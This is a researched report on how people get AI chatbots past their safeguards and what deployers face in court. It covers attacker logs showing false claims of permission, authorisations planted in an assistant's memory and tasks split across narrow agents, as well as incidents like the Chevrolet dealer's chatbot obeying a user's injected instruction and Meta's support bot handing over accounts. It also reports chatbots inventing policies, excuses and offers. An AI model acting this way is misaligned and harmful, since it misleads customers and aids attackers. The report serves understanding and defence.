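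Pranks require even less commitment. The developers who got Chipotle's ordering chatbot to write code were mostly showing that it could be done. The image prompt that Mindgard altered had become popular because it made funny pictures.

Other users want an answer that the model should have given them. A nurse who asks what dose is lethal in order to avoid it, and gets a refusal, may add a false story to a legitimate question. Someone counting jailbreaks from the text alone would not distinguish the nurse from a poisoner. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) studied how 92 people of varied expertise wrote jailbreaks, but it does not establish users' usual motives either, because researchers had asked the participants to write them.

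There is no good public estimate of what proportion of chatbot users try this, or of how many have each motive. Shen and colleagues' data give a rough idea of what people post. Jailbreaks made up 4.6 percent of the prompts they collected from FlowGPT, a website where anyone could post prompts, and 0.6 percent of those from AIPRM, a browser extension for finding ready-made prompts. These figures count posted prompts, each of which may have had thousands of users or none.

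### Logs from attackers' machines

Coding assistants often save prompts in files on the user's computer. Some attackers accidentally left such files exposed on the internet, as Talos researcher Nick Biasini explained in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Talos collected logs from Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, and published its analysis on 4 August 2026.

Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* sorts the activity into three kinds: writing malicious software, expanding criminal operations, and looking for weaknesses in other people's systems. Most of the time, the attacker claimed to have permission or to own the equipment, and the model went ahead. Calling the work a hacking competition or a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report weaknesses, also helped. The researchers found no ciphers or other elaborate disguises. Claimed authority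 had a much smaller effect in the 2026 persuasion experiment, but security work is unusual because permission is what makes it legal.

One operator wanted to send test messages to tens of millions of email addresses. The assistant objected that the recipients had no account with the sender and called the plan close to phishing. When the operator replied that the recipients were former users of the site, the assistant withdrew its objection and suggested that the datasets' names, which pointed to other companies, were only internal labels. The operator had not offered that explanation, and other parts of the logs contradicted it.

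Some attackers stored their claim of authorisation so that it carried over between sessions. One fraud operator wrote into an assistant's memory that all targets were approved in advance, and the assistant read this at the start of every session. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) likewise identifies planted configuration files, which an agent loads and trusts each time, as the bypass that lasts.

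Others split the work into parts that looked innocent. The operators of a toolkit called Hephaestus divided each break-in among more than a dozen AI agents with narrow roles and gave them 15 written procedures. No agent was given the whole aim, and the instructions used neutral verbs in place of aggressive ones. Talos found little or no sign of refusals, and the operators broke into a series of targets, mainly in Southeast Asia. Glukhov and colleagues had described this weakness in theory.

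Refusals do appear elsewhere in the logs:

- A person building a tool to flood websites with traffic claimed to be testing protection for a home network. The model resisted once the messages revealed nearly 2,000 Android televisions under the person's control, but by then it had written the basic tool.
- A Spanish-speaking attacker spent a long time trying to persuade a model to probe apps on the messaging service Telegram. It kept refusing, so the attacker switched to a model without safeguards, which did the work. In one case the resulting agent copied a database with more than 1,300 users.
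- A Portuguese-speaking security tester was asked for written authorisation before the assistant would run one exploit. In other sessions a bare claim to own the site was enough.
- Several inexperienced bug hunters met repeated demands for proof of permission. Repeating that the work was for a bug bounty sometimes got them past these.

Talos concludes that safeguards "did not provide much protection" across every model and platform it saw. The cases support a narrower conclusion, that an attacker who met a refusal often had an easy way round it. Talos does not say how many logs it collected or how many requests the models refused, so readers cannot calculate a success rate from "most of the time". Some cases also provide no evidence about safeguards. For one credential thief, the researchers recovered instruction files and tools but no conversation. For a group of hijacked computers mining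 cryptocurrency, the recovered chats do not show that AI built the mining software.

### How much skill still matters

The logs also show large differences in what people achieved once the model agreed to help. According to Talos, novices could produce working malware but had trouble fixing or extending it. The person with the televisions understood little of the code and had to argue with the model over every repair. Skilled attackers built platforms that could run much of an operation unattended.

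The bulk-mail operator understood how email providers judge senders, but this did not make up for a lack of programming knowledge. The operator left nearly all the programming to the assistant, which spent much of its time repairing faults that its own earlier changes had caused. A feature that proves an email's origin stayed broken for the whole recorded period, and Gmail began to limit the messages.

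Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and scored each from 0 to 100 for the threat the person posed, how much the model had contributed and the actual or possible damage. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for about 8 percent of its variation.

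The two findings are compatible, because Talos judged the quality of what attackers built, while the Anthropic score measures how worrying the activity was. An unskilled attacker inside a hospital network may deserve a higher score than an expert writing malware at home. Guru and colleagues found that the highest-risk accounts differed from the rest by using Claude inside networks they had already entered. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used it to move between machines within a network, while 560 used it to develop malware.

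### What vendors report about their own users

Vendors have recorded the same lies. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an attacker linked to China who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system the attacker had already broken into. When Gemini declined, the attacker claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition, received useful advice, and reused the story for other tasks. An Iranian state group posed as a student finishing a university project, or as someone writing a paper.

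Google points out that the competition prompts would have been harmless coming from a real competitor. But an investigator can use whatever else the user reveals. The Iranian group pasted in a script containing the address of its control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the whole campaign.

The pretexts had changed only slightly by the following spring. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) gives examples of attackers telling Gemini to act as a senior security auditor. It also describes more professional ways of getting access, including software that automatically registers new accounts and exploits free trials.

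OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks of abusive accounts that the company had disrupted since February 2024. OpenAI reports that in one case ChatGPT refused a Russian-speaking operator's direct requests for malicious code, and the operator used several accounts to ask for components instead. That matches the splitting of requests in the Talos logs, although here the refusals at least forced the operator to change approach.

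OpenAI and Anthropic differ on how much their models help attackers. In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that attackers were using its models to speed up old methods and were gaining no new offensive abilities from them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes lone operators running campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Models improved a great deal between the two reports, but each company also chose its own cases, and Anthropic states that its examples are the most notable ones, not typical misuse.

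Guru and colleagues' figures need similar care. The share of banned accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year they studied to 56 percent in the second. They accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also included only accounts with enough evidence to classify, which probably favours heavy users of Claude.

### Who is missing

The Talos logs over-represent careless attackers, since careful ones do not leave files open to the internet. They also over-represent tools that save logs on the user's machine, so someone who types into a chatbot's website may never appear. If careless attackers tell simpler lies, the absence of elaborate jailbreaks may partly reflect whose files were exposed. But attackers whose simple lies worked had no reason to try anything harder.

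A vendor can see its own users' activity in far more detail, but not what they do after they leave for another service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. OpenAI might therefore record a refusal and a banned account while the attacker finishes the work with another company's model. A vendor can also miss misuse of its own model, because an attacker who lies convincingly and asks for ordinary code looks like a legitimate customer. Vendors' records are most useful for showing which pretexts eventually failed.

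Observers in different positions also report different choices between commercial models and ones without safeguards. Talos watched attackers abandon a model that refused. Check Point, which sells security products, finds that most attackers still prefer jailbroken mainstream models to models they run themselves. Some sellers of "criminal" AI also use mainstream models. Google found that Xanthorox, advertised as a private, self-hosted system, ran on commercial products including Gemini, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*.

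The sources have different commercial interests. Biasini, who advised companies not to trust the models' safeguards, works for a company that sells an alternative to them. Vendors want to show that they catch abusers, and have less reason to publicise the ones they found late. But Talos, Google and OpenAI had different material and different things to sell, and all three describe attackers getting help by changing the stated purpose of a request or asking for harmless-looking parts of what they want. Their agreement on these methods is therefore more persuasive than any one company's verdict on safeguards.

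### Bans and lawsuits

The same prompt can be innocent or criminal depending on who sends it, so vendors also act against people, which their terms of use allow them to do. OpenAI's terms, for example, forbid users to bypass its protective measures whether or not any harm follows, so even a prankster can break them.

The usual penalty is to close the account. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all do this. They say they use what they learn to improve their classifiers, and that they share some findings with other companies or the authorities. A ban interrupts the attacker's work, and the attacker loses any history or stored instructions in the account, though automated registration makes the loss smaller.

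Stolen access is harder to deal with, because closing a compromised account also cuts off the company that owns it. Talos found attackers who appeared to be using compromised company accounts, and Anthropic describes a criminal who attacked other organisations for about three weeks using one stolen key, the code that lets a company's software call the model. The vendor would have a similar problem blocking one visitor to the kitchenware shop. Visitors have no account with the vendor, which sees only the shop's traffic, so only the shop can shut out one of them.

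Lawsuits are much rarer. Microsoft filed one in federal court in Virginia in December 2024, and in February 2025 it named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It accused them of belonging to a group that used stolen customer credentials to reach its AI services, bypassed the safeguards and sold access to others, who made harmful images, including intimate images of celebrities. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on. Because the case involved stolen credentials and a business selling access, it is a poor guide to how a court would treat a paying customer who merely reworded a question.

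### Researchers acting in good faith

People who test safeguards to report weaknesses do many of the same things as attackers, and a vendor's monitoring may not distinguish between them. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued that the fear of losing an account or being sued discourages independent testing. They asked vendors to commit not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow disclosure rules, or suspend their accounts.

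Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the main computer crime statute for good-faith security research. The policy does not stop a company from suing or a vendor from closing an account. It was written with conventional security flaws in mind, and it is less clear whether coaxing a chatbot into an offensive or dangerous answer counts as security research.

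Some users in the logs falsely claim to be researchers, which makes it hard for vendors to trust the claim. Vendors can check people beforehand. Bug bounties give named participants permission for a particular test, and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program offers defenders verified access, which should reduce Bianco's safety penalty. Neither arrangement covers somebody who stumbles on a weakness and reports it afterwards. A vendor can give permission only for its own systems, so a researcher who wants to test the kitchenware shop's chatbot still has to ask the shop.

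## Incidents at organisations that deployed a chatbot

Companies often learn of a weakness in their chatbot from screenshots posted online. These incidents have different causes, although journalists tend to treat them as one kind of failure. Some users set out to manipulate the chatbot. Others ask an honest question and get a wrong answer, which involves no prompt injection. People also use a chatbot for tasks it was not deployed for, such as writing code, and may not need a trick to do it.

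Which fix would have helped depends on what caused the incident. Training a model to resist manipulation does not help a customer who asked an ordinary question and got an invented answer.

| Incident | Cause | Known loss to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, December 2023 | Manipulation, and use outside the role | Use of the chatbot |
| DPD, January 2024 | Manipulation, after a faulty update | Temporary use of the chatbot's AI part |
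| Cursor, April 2025 | Honest question | A refund, and an unknown number of subscriptions |
| British online shop, February 2026 | Manipulation | A cancelled order |
| Chipotle, March 2026 | Use outside the role | Some computing |
| Meta, May 2026 | Manipulation | Control of customers' accounts |
| BMW Toronto, June 2026 | Honest question | About C$7,000 |

### A car for a dollar

In December 2023 Chris White, a musician and software engineer in California, was looking at cars on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville when a chat window opened. White noticed that the chatbot ran on ChatGPT and asked it for a Python script to see how general it was, according to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023). The chatbot wrote the script, although White had given no pretext for the request. The screenshots spread from Mastodon to X, and other people began testing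 the chatbot.

Chris Bakke told a GM dealer's chatbot to agree with anything a customer said and to describe each answer as a legally binding offer. Bakke then asked for a 2024 Tahoe, a large SUV, with a maximum budget of one dollar. The chatbot replied "That's a deal" and called it a legally binding offer, according to GM Authority's *GM Dealer Chat Bot Agrees To Sell 2024 Chevy Tahoe For $1* (2023). The model had followed instructions in a user's message as if they came from the system prompt.

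Other users got a Chevrolet chatbot to recommend a Tesla and to promise a free car to someone claiming to be OpenAI's chief executive. The dealer honoured none of the offers, according to DailyAI's *Chevy dealer's chatbot tricked into selling car for $1* (2023).

Fullpath, which had built the chatbot on a model trained by OpenAI, shut it down on the Watsonville site. Several hundred other dealers were using the same product. General Motors, which makes Chevrolets, told GM Authority that dealers choose such tools independently. The headlines named Chevrolet or GM, although the dealer had put the chatbot on its website.

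A few days later, Fullpath's chief executive wrote in *What Really Happened When Fullpath's ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral* (Horwitz, 2023) that people had made 3,000 attempts to get the chatbot to say silly things and that 99 percent had failed, which leaves about 30 successes. Horwitz also reported hundreds of attempts to "hack" it, all of which failed. An earlier company statement, printed in The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership's AI Chatbot*, had reported more than 3,000 hacking attempts and said that the chatbot thwarted every one. The two accounts agree only if the earlier statement meant attempts to steal dealership data.

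A Business Insider reporter read some of the logs and confirmed that the chatbot had often refused silly requests and insisted on talking about cars. This supports Fullpath's general claim, but not the 99 percent figure. Horwitz does not say whether an attempt means one message or a long conversation, and Fullpath was judging its own product.

The figure may also include attempts made after Fullpath tightened the chatbot's limits. When reporters tested it about a day after the first posts, it refused every question unrelated to cars, according to The Autopian's *Chevy dealers AI chatbot allegedly recommended Fords, gave free access to ChatGPT*. If 2,000 of the 3,000 attempts came after the change and all failed, the success rate before the change would have been 3 percent, not 1 percent.

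Those reporters never saw the silly answers themselves and relied on screenshots, which people can fake. Horwitz removed most of that doubt by admitting that users got a poem, a Python script, the one-dollar price and the Tesla recommendation. Reporters also tried and failed to buy cars for a dollar from other dealers that used Fullpath's chatbot, in The Autopian's test and in Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots*. By then Fullpath had released an update that identified and banned pranksters, so these failures are weak evidence of how the product behaved before the publicity.

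The dealer lost the use of its chatbot and probably some staff time. Fullpath had to deal with the publicity but also tried to profit from it. Horwitz's post ends by offering new customers a free 30-day trial "in honor of the viral traffic".

### A delivery firm's chatbot swears

Ashley Beauchamp, a classical musician in London, contacted the parcel company DPD in January 2024 about a missing parcel. DPD's chatbot could not help or connect Beauchamp to a person, so Beauchamp asked it for a joke and then for a poem about a useless chatbot. *AI chatbot calls itself 'useless,' writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that the chatbot also swore when asked to, after saying it was not allowed to.

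Beauchamp asked DPD's chatbot to recommend better delivery firms and to exaggerate its hatred of DPD. The BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer* reports that the chatbot called DPD the worst delivery firm in the world. Beauchamp got this answer with a plain request, without a false identity or hidden instruction, which suggests that the limits on the chatbot's tone were very weak at the time.

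DPD blamed an error after a system update the day before and immediately disabled the AI part of the chatbot. It said it had used AI in its chat successfully for years. By that account, the cause was partly a software fault and partly a user who exploited it, but DPD did not explain what the update had changed. By the following Monday the chatbot seemed to be working again, though perhaps without the AI part that had sworn.

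There is good evidence that the conversation took place. Beauchamp published screenshots, and TechInformed reported that DPD had confirmed they came from its customer service chatbot. Beauchamp still did not have the parcel, which DPD had apparently sent back.

### An hour of haggling

The British shop's case is potentially more expensive and much harder to check. On 6 February 2026 the owner of a small online business asked for legal advice in an anonymous Reddit post. According to Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article on a law journal's website, a customer had spent about an hour persuading the shop's chatbot to create a discount and then keep raising it. The discount reached 80 percent, and the chatbot produced a code for it.

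By the owner's account, the customer used gradual escalation and some flattery. The customer first got the chatbot to show how good it was at percentages. The conversation then moved on to discounts on an imaginary order, and the customer acted impressed as the offers rose.

The chatbot had made up the discount code, so it did not work at the checkout. The customer paid a deposit on an order of more than £8,000 and typed the code into the comments. If £8,000 was the full price, the discount was worth at least £6,400. The owner refunded the deposit, cancelled the order and explained that the code was invalid. dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, reports that the customer threatened to sue.

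Both accounts come from the owner's post, so they do not corroborate each other. The post doesn't name the shop, and the customer's side is missing. The owner also had a reason to stress how long and deliberate the manipulation was, because readers were advising on whether the shop could refuse the order. The experiments on conversations make the method plausible, but the incident is weak evidence that shops are manipulated this way.

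Even if the other details are uncertain, it matters that the chatbot could write a code but could not make the checkout accept it. The owner therefore had time to stop the order before sending any goods.

### A chatbot with power over accounts

In March 2026 Meta introduced a support chatbot that could resolve account problems from start to finish, including by resetting passwords. In late May instructions for tricking it spread on Telegram. Attackers then briefly defaced the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and a senior official of the US Space Force, as Krebs on Security (2026) reported.

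The attackers tricked Meta AI into giving them access to Instagram accounts by pretending to be locked out. Cawley (2026), in *Hackers Gained Access to Instagram Accounts by Tricking Meta AI*, puts the number of affected accounts in the tens of thousands. The lie resembles the false claims of permission in Talos's logs, but here the chatbot itself carried out the harmful action.

Meta said it had fixed the problem. The next day, more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. The defaced accounts are solid evidence that the method had worked. The later reports and claims are weaker evidence that it still did, since people who trade such methods like to boast and owners may not notice for days that an account has been stolen.

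### Honest questions and wrong answers

In June 2026 Zack Giacomelli faced a large repair bill for a 2021 BMW X3 and asked BMW Toronto, which had sold the car, whether it would buy it back. The dealership's AI chatbot, "Quinn", offered C$27,162.79 by text message, the amount Giacomelli still owed on the car. He asked for C$28,000, and Quinn answered that this "sounds reasonable", according to The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot*. Quinn then proposed a meeting that afternoon to complete the deal.

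Soon afterwards a salesperson phoned to withdraw the offer, explaining that Quinn was a chatbot and that the dealership would pay at most C$20,000. Carscoops reports that Giacomelli had not known Quinn was a chatbot, and that it had never identified itself as AI.

Asking for more money was ordinary haggling and did not cause the error. The sales manager told the broadcaster CBC that an employee's miscommunication had led the chatbot to mistake the loan balance for the price the dealership was willing to pay (Edelstein, 2026, *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3*). A model with perfect resistance to prompt injection could have made the same offer.

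The dealership reinstated the original figure after CBC contacted it, and Giacomelli accepted. The dealership paid about C$7,000 more than it had wanted to, although its final loss depends on the car's resale price. People now make its buy-back offers, according to motors.mega.mu's *BMW Dealer Pays Up After AI Chatbot Makes Costly X3 Offer* (2026), and it plans to tell customers more clearly when they are dealing with AI, according to AutoSpies. The evidence is unusually good because Giacomelli kept the messages and a named manager explained the mistake.

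Cursor, a programming tool made by Anysphere, had a similar problem in April 2025. Users found that the software logged them out when they switched devices. When one asked customer support about this, a chatbot named "Sam" replied by email that each subscription covered only one device as a security feature, as eWeek reports. Cursor had no such policy.

The invented rule made a repairable fault look like a permanent restriction, which programmers who work on several machines could not accept. The correction came three hours later, according to CX Network, by which time many users had threatened to cancel.

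Anysphere's co-founder Michael Truell apologised and confirmed that the answer came from "a front-line AI support bot", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*. According to Fanatical Futurist's *Another AI bot causes a mess after inventing a company policy* (2025), the company refunded the user and traced the logouts to a change meant to make sessions more secure. It also began to label answers written by AI. The original Reddit post is gone, but Truell's admission leaves little doubt about what happened.

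Chatbots at other companies made such errors in 2026 without customers having to manipulate them. The toilet paper company Who Gives A Crap took its chatbot offline after it gave out false information, and in April Facebook's support chatbot invented a ticket number for a customer, according to CX Foundation (2026).

### Using the chatbot for something else

People who want a company's chatbot to do unrelated work are usually looking for amusement or free computing. Some people did more than type coding questions into the chat window of Chipotle's chatbot, Pepper. The developer Maksim Soltan worked out how the window communicated with Chipotle's servers. Gizmodo reports that this inspired Rob Dezendorf to connect Pepper to an open-source coding tool and publish the result. His project page also explained how to do the same with other large retailers' chatbots.

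Chipotle quickly changed its product to block this. Yafit Lev-Aritz, a law professor, told Gizmodo that the company's costs were not meaningfully affected and that damages would be hard to quantify. That assessment fits a short-lived prank, but the cost could grow if many people adopted such a tool, because a coding program can send requests all day, while a customer sends only a few. When software sends the requests, the deployer also has an access control problem, which a better system prompt would only partly solve.

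Users got the clothing company Gap's chatbot to talk about sex toys and Nazi Germany, and its supplier, Sierra, apologised to Gap, according to The Information's *Corporate chatbots gone wild*. Sierra blamed one "bad actor" who had tried to jailbreak the chatbots of more than a dozen clients. According to EMARKETER's *Gap's AI chatbot slip-up spotlights rising brand safety concerns*, Sierra said its abuse detection had stopped every attempt except those on Gap's chatbot, whose safeguards were misconfigured. The chatbot stayed online after Sierra corrected the settings.

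Sierra blames a hostile user and a wrong setting. That may well be true, but it is also a more comfortable explanation for a supplier than a weakness in its product. The Information's reporter also got the chatbots of two other software companies to stray from their subjects, apparently just by asking. Glean's advised on how much vodka to buy for a party, and AutoRabit's answered a question about the dose of a hallucinogenic drug.

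A chatbot's answers about drugs or injuries can do more harm than an unwanted Python script, because bad advice could hurt the person who follows it.

### Harm to reputation

There is little evidence that public ridicule does companies lasting harm, though they often fear it more than a bad deal. The best-documented effect is attention. One of Beauchamp's posts about DPD had 800,000 views within 24 hours, according to the BBC, and nearly two million by the time Digital Trends wrote about it.

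The number of views is a poor measure of lost business. Many of the people who read the poem probably lived outside DPD's market, and the shop, not the person waiting for the parcel, usually chooses the courier. DPD would lose most if retailers left, and they are likely to care more about prices and late parcels than about a swearing chatbot.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that publishes machine-written summaries of AI incidents. OECD's *DPD AI Chatbot Disabled After Swearing and Criticism* (2024) says the chatbot directly harmed the company's reputation, but bases this on the swearing and criticism themselves. That is a reasonable guess, but readers could easily mistake it for a finding. The monitor's entry on BMW Toronto, OECD's *BMW Toronto AI Chatbot Offers Incorrect Buy-Back Price, Causing Customer Harm* (2026), has better evidence for the emotional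 harm it mentions, since Giacomelli described feeling embarrassed and angry.

Cursor is the only one of these cases where customers reportedly left. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) begins with "a wave of cancellations" but later mentions only reports that users were cancelling, without a number. eWeek and CX Network describe threats to cancel. The one former user Goldman names had stopped using Cursor because of a different fault and repetitive replies from customer support.

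Anysphere's annual revenue had reached $100 million, so even many cancellations might have made little difference. If 1,000 customers paying $20 a month had left for good, the company would have lost $240,000 a year, or about 0.24% of its revenue. Customers who left because they believed the invented policy might also have returned after the correction.

Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026) reported that dealers were still discussing the BMW Toronto case in September, three months after the incident. This discussion may make other dealers more careful, but it does not show that any driver avoided BMW Toronto.

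Insurance provides no better measure of what ridicule costs an organisation. Lloyd's of London has offered cover for losses caused by AI errors since May 2025, according to PYMNTS, but the policies pay for court claims by customers and others harmed by a faulty AI product.

These incidents may still have harmed the companies, since a customer who quietly goes elsewhere doesn't appear in a news report. To detect the effect, someone would have to compare a company's sales or cancellations before and after an incident with those of similar companies over the same period. The coverage of these incidents includes screenshots and view counts, but not this comparison.

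### Why these cases cannot give a rate

News reports cannot show how often chatbots fail, because they include neither the total number of failures nor the number of conversations. Incident collections have the same limitation because they depend on press coverage. The OECD's monitor, for example, gathers its cases automatically from news sources, according to *インシデント 1039*, the Japanese version of the AI Incident Database's entry on Cursor.

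Each case also became public for its own reason. Pranksters publish their successes because they want an audience. The British shop's owner wanted legal advice. Giacomelli went to a broadcaster after the dealership withdrew its offer, and the case would not have become public if the dealership had paid at once. A customer who believes a wrong answer about returns may never find out, so honest errors probably make up a much larger share of all incidents than of reported ones. Successful fraud may be missing too, since criminals have good reason to keep a working method secret.

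Fullpath's figures come closest to a rate, though the rate depends on what one counts. About 30 of 3,000 attempts succeeded, or 1 percent. Horwitz also wrote that the company's chatbots handled thousands of conversations a day, so the share of all conversations that went wrong over a normal month would be far smaller. Of several hundred dealers, one made the news. Sierra reported one failure among more than a dozen targeted clients, but didn't say how many attempts each received.

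The kitchenware shop couldn't use any of these numbers to estimate how often its own chatbot will make a bad offer, because its system prompt, customers and checkout differ from Fullpath's, and pranksters might never find its chatbot. Reading a random sample of its own conversation logs, and not only the ones that led to complaints, would be a better guide.

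## When a chatbot's promise binds the company

The Watsonville dealer never handed over a car for a dollar, but BMW Toronto paid the price its chatbot had named. No court ordered either outcome. Courts and tribunals have so far ruled on only a few disputes over what a company's chatbot told someone, and none involved a user who had tricked the chatbot into giving its answer.

Someone who wants to hold a company to its chatbot's words can take three legal routes. They can argue that the words formed a contract, so the company must keep the promise or pay what it was worth. They can argue that the company carelessly gave them false information and must compensate them for the money they lost by relying on it, whether or not there was a contract. Or they can argue that the statement broke consumer or competition law. A consumer association can often bring this kind of claim even if no customer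 has lost money, and it usually wants an order stopping the company from repeating the statement.

### A refund the airline did not offer

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline's chatbot said that people who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page that contradicted it. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets and applied for the refund within a week. The airline later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but refused to pay.

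The ruling, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), came from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia. Moffatt had not named a legal ground, and the tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. To succeed on that ground, a customer must show that the company owed them a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

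Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. The page with the correct information did not help the airline, because customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another.

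The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the flights would have cost at the bereavement fare. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. (Two slips in the tribunal's arithmetic appear to have cost Moffatt C$20.)

In the Air Canada case, the tribunal awarded damages for bad information and never decided that the chatbot had made a contract. Helms, Krieser and Wolf (2024), in *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts?*, write that the tribunal "enforced the chatbot's promise", which is more or less true financially because it measured the loss against the discounted fare. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but did not supply a copy of them, so the case is little guide to how far written terms can protect a company.

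Hedley (2024), in a message to a private-law mailing list, called *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* a low-level decision that analysed the problem only superficially. That is fair, since Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and there was no oral hearing. Two years later, however, a much higher court also refused to treat a chatbot as separate from the company that deployed it.

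### A clinic's false titles

Aesthetify, a German company, offers cosmetic treatments. Its managing directors, who call themselves Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, are doctors but have no specialist qualification in plastic surgery. When asked on 3 April 2025 whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the chatbot on the company's website said yes. In reply to two further questions, it gave them specialist titles that do not exist. Each answer ended with an offer to book an appointment.

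Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, demanded €260 in costs and a signed undertaking not to repeat the claims, with a penalty for any breach. Aesthetify immediately switched the chatbot off and had it corrected, but would not sign or pay. The association sued, and on 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled in its favour. The court prohibited the company from repeating the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and ordered it to pay the €260.

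Aesthetify had argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that no human had decided on the answers, and that the developer had trained it only on accurate text from the company's website. The court regarded the chatbot as a technical tool the company used to talk to customers. It relied on a 2021 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice that the operator of software that assembled contracts from a user's answers was responsible for the result, even though no human had worked on it.

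The Hamm court accepted that the older software used passages people had written in advance, while a chatbot might not. It thought this made no difference, because in both cases the operator had chosen to use the system and could set its limits. Aesthetify had shown that it could set limits when it stopped the false answers with an added instruction and a filter for the German word for "specialist".

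The court added that the company would have lost even if the law had required only reasonable precautions. Patients were obviously going to ask about qualifications, so a careful company would have foreseen the error and could easily have prevented it. This part of the reasoning would be harder to apply to an answer that nobody could have predicted.

It also left open whether a different rule applies when a user provokes a false answer with a slanted question, because the questions in this case were neither slanted nor leading. This is the closest any of the rulings comes to the subject of prompt injection.

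The law firm Härting advises companies to act quickly when they receive such a complaint. Aesthetify did, but correcting the chatbot was not enough, because under German law the risk of a repeat normally remains until the company signs an undertaking with a penalty.

The ruling is not final. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the legal questions were new, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) described the case as still on appeal in June. No decision from the higher court appears to have been reported since. *KI-Chatbots* (2026), a German trade article for insurance brokers, still cited the Hamm ruling in late November.

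DLA Piper suggests that courts may be moving towards holding companies "effectively" strictly liable for their chatbots, meaning liable even if they were careful. That fits the Hamm court's main reasoning, which did not depend on carelessness, but fits the Canadian case less well, because the tribunal had to find that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care.

### A bet the provider did not have to pay

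*AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) describes a Chinese case in which the court reached a different result. In June 2025 a user surnamed Liang asked an AI platform about a university for a sibling's application, and the chatbot gave the wrong location for the main campus. When Liang objected, the chatbot promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. It admitted the mistake after he produced official admissions documents. Liang then sued the developer for 9,999 yuan.

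The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim. It held that an AI system has no legal capacity and cannot make a legally recognised declaration of intent, so the promise was not an offer from the developer. It also found that the developer had met its obligations regarding the wrong information through its user agreement and its warnings about possible errors, and that an incorrect answer did not by itself infringe Liang's rights. Neither side appealed.

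The Canadian tribunal and the Chinese court both treated the chatbot as not being a legal person. From this, the tribunal concluded that the chatbot's words were the company's own, while the court concluded that nobody had made the promise. Their reasoning is hard to reconcile, but differences in the facts may explain the different results just as well.

Air Canada deployed a chatbot that described the airline's own fares to a customer about to buy a ticket, so the airline knew the right answer and could have made sure the chatbot gave it. The developer in Hangzhou supplied a general-purpose chatbot, and the question was about a campus the developer didn't run. No developer can check every answer about every university. Moffatt also spent about C$1,640 relying on the chatbot's answer, while Li mentions no comparable expense by Liang, who discovered the error himself.

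Moffatt did not have to prove that the chatbot had made a binding promise, but Liang's claim to the 100,000 yuan depended on such a promise. A Chinese court could still hold an airline responsible for the fare information its chatbot gives, and a Canadian tribunal would probably not make a developer pay out on a bet its chatbot made.

### A promise too vague to enforce

In the United States, a man named Smith sent Substack, which hosts blogs and newsletters, between 20 and 30 emails about unflattering posts on one of its blogs and got no reply. Between February and May 2024 he asked the company's support chatbot, more and more insistently, whether Substack responded to complaints and emails. The chatbot kept answering yes. Substack still did not respond, and Smith sued. *Can You Sue Over Assurances Made by Company's Customer Service AI Chatbot?*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy,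 reprints much of the federal magistrate judge's ruling in *Smith v. Substack* (2024).

Smith relied on promissory estoppel, a doctrine that can make a promise binding without a contract if someone acted on it and was worse off as a result. The judge found the chatbot's promise too indefinite because it did not specify how or when Substack would respond. Without a deadline, Substack could in theory still keep the promise.

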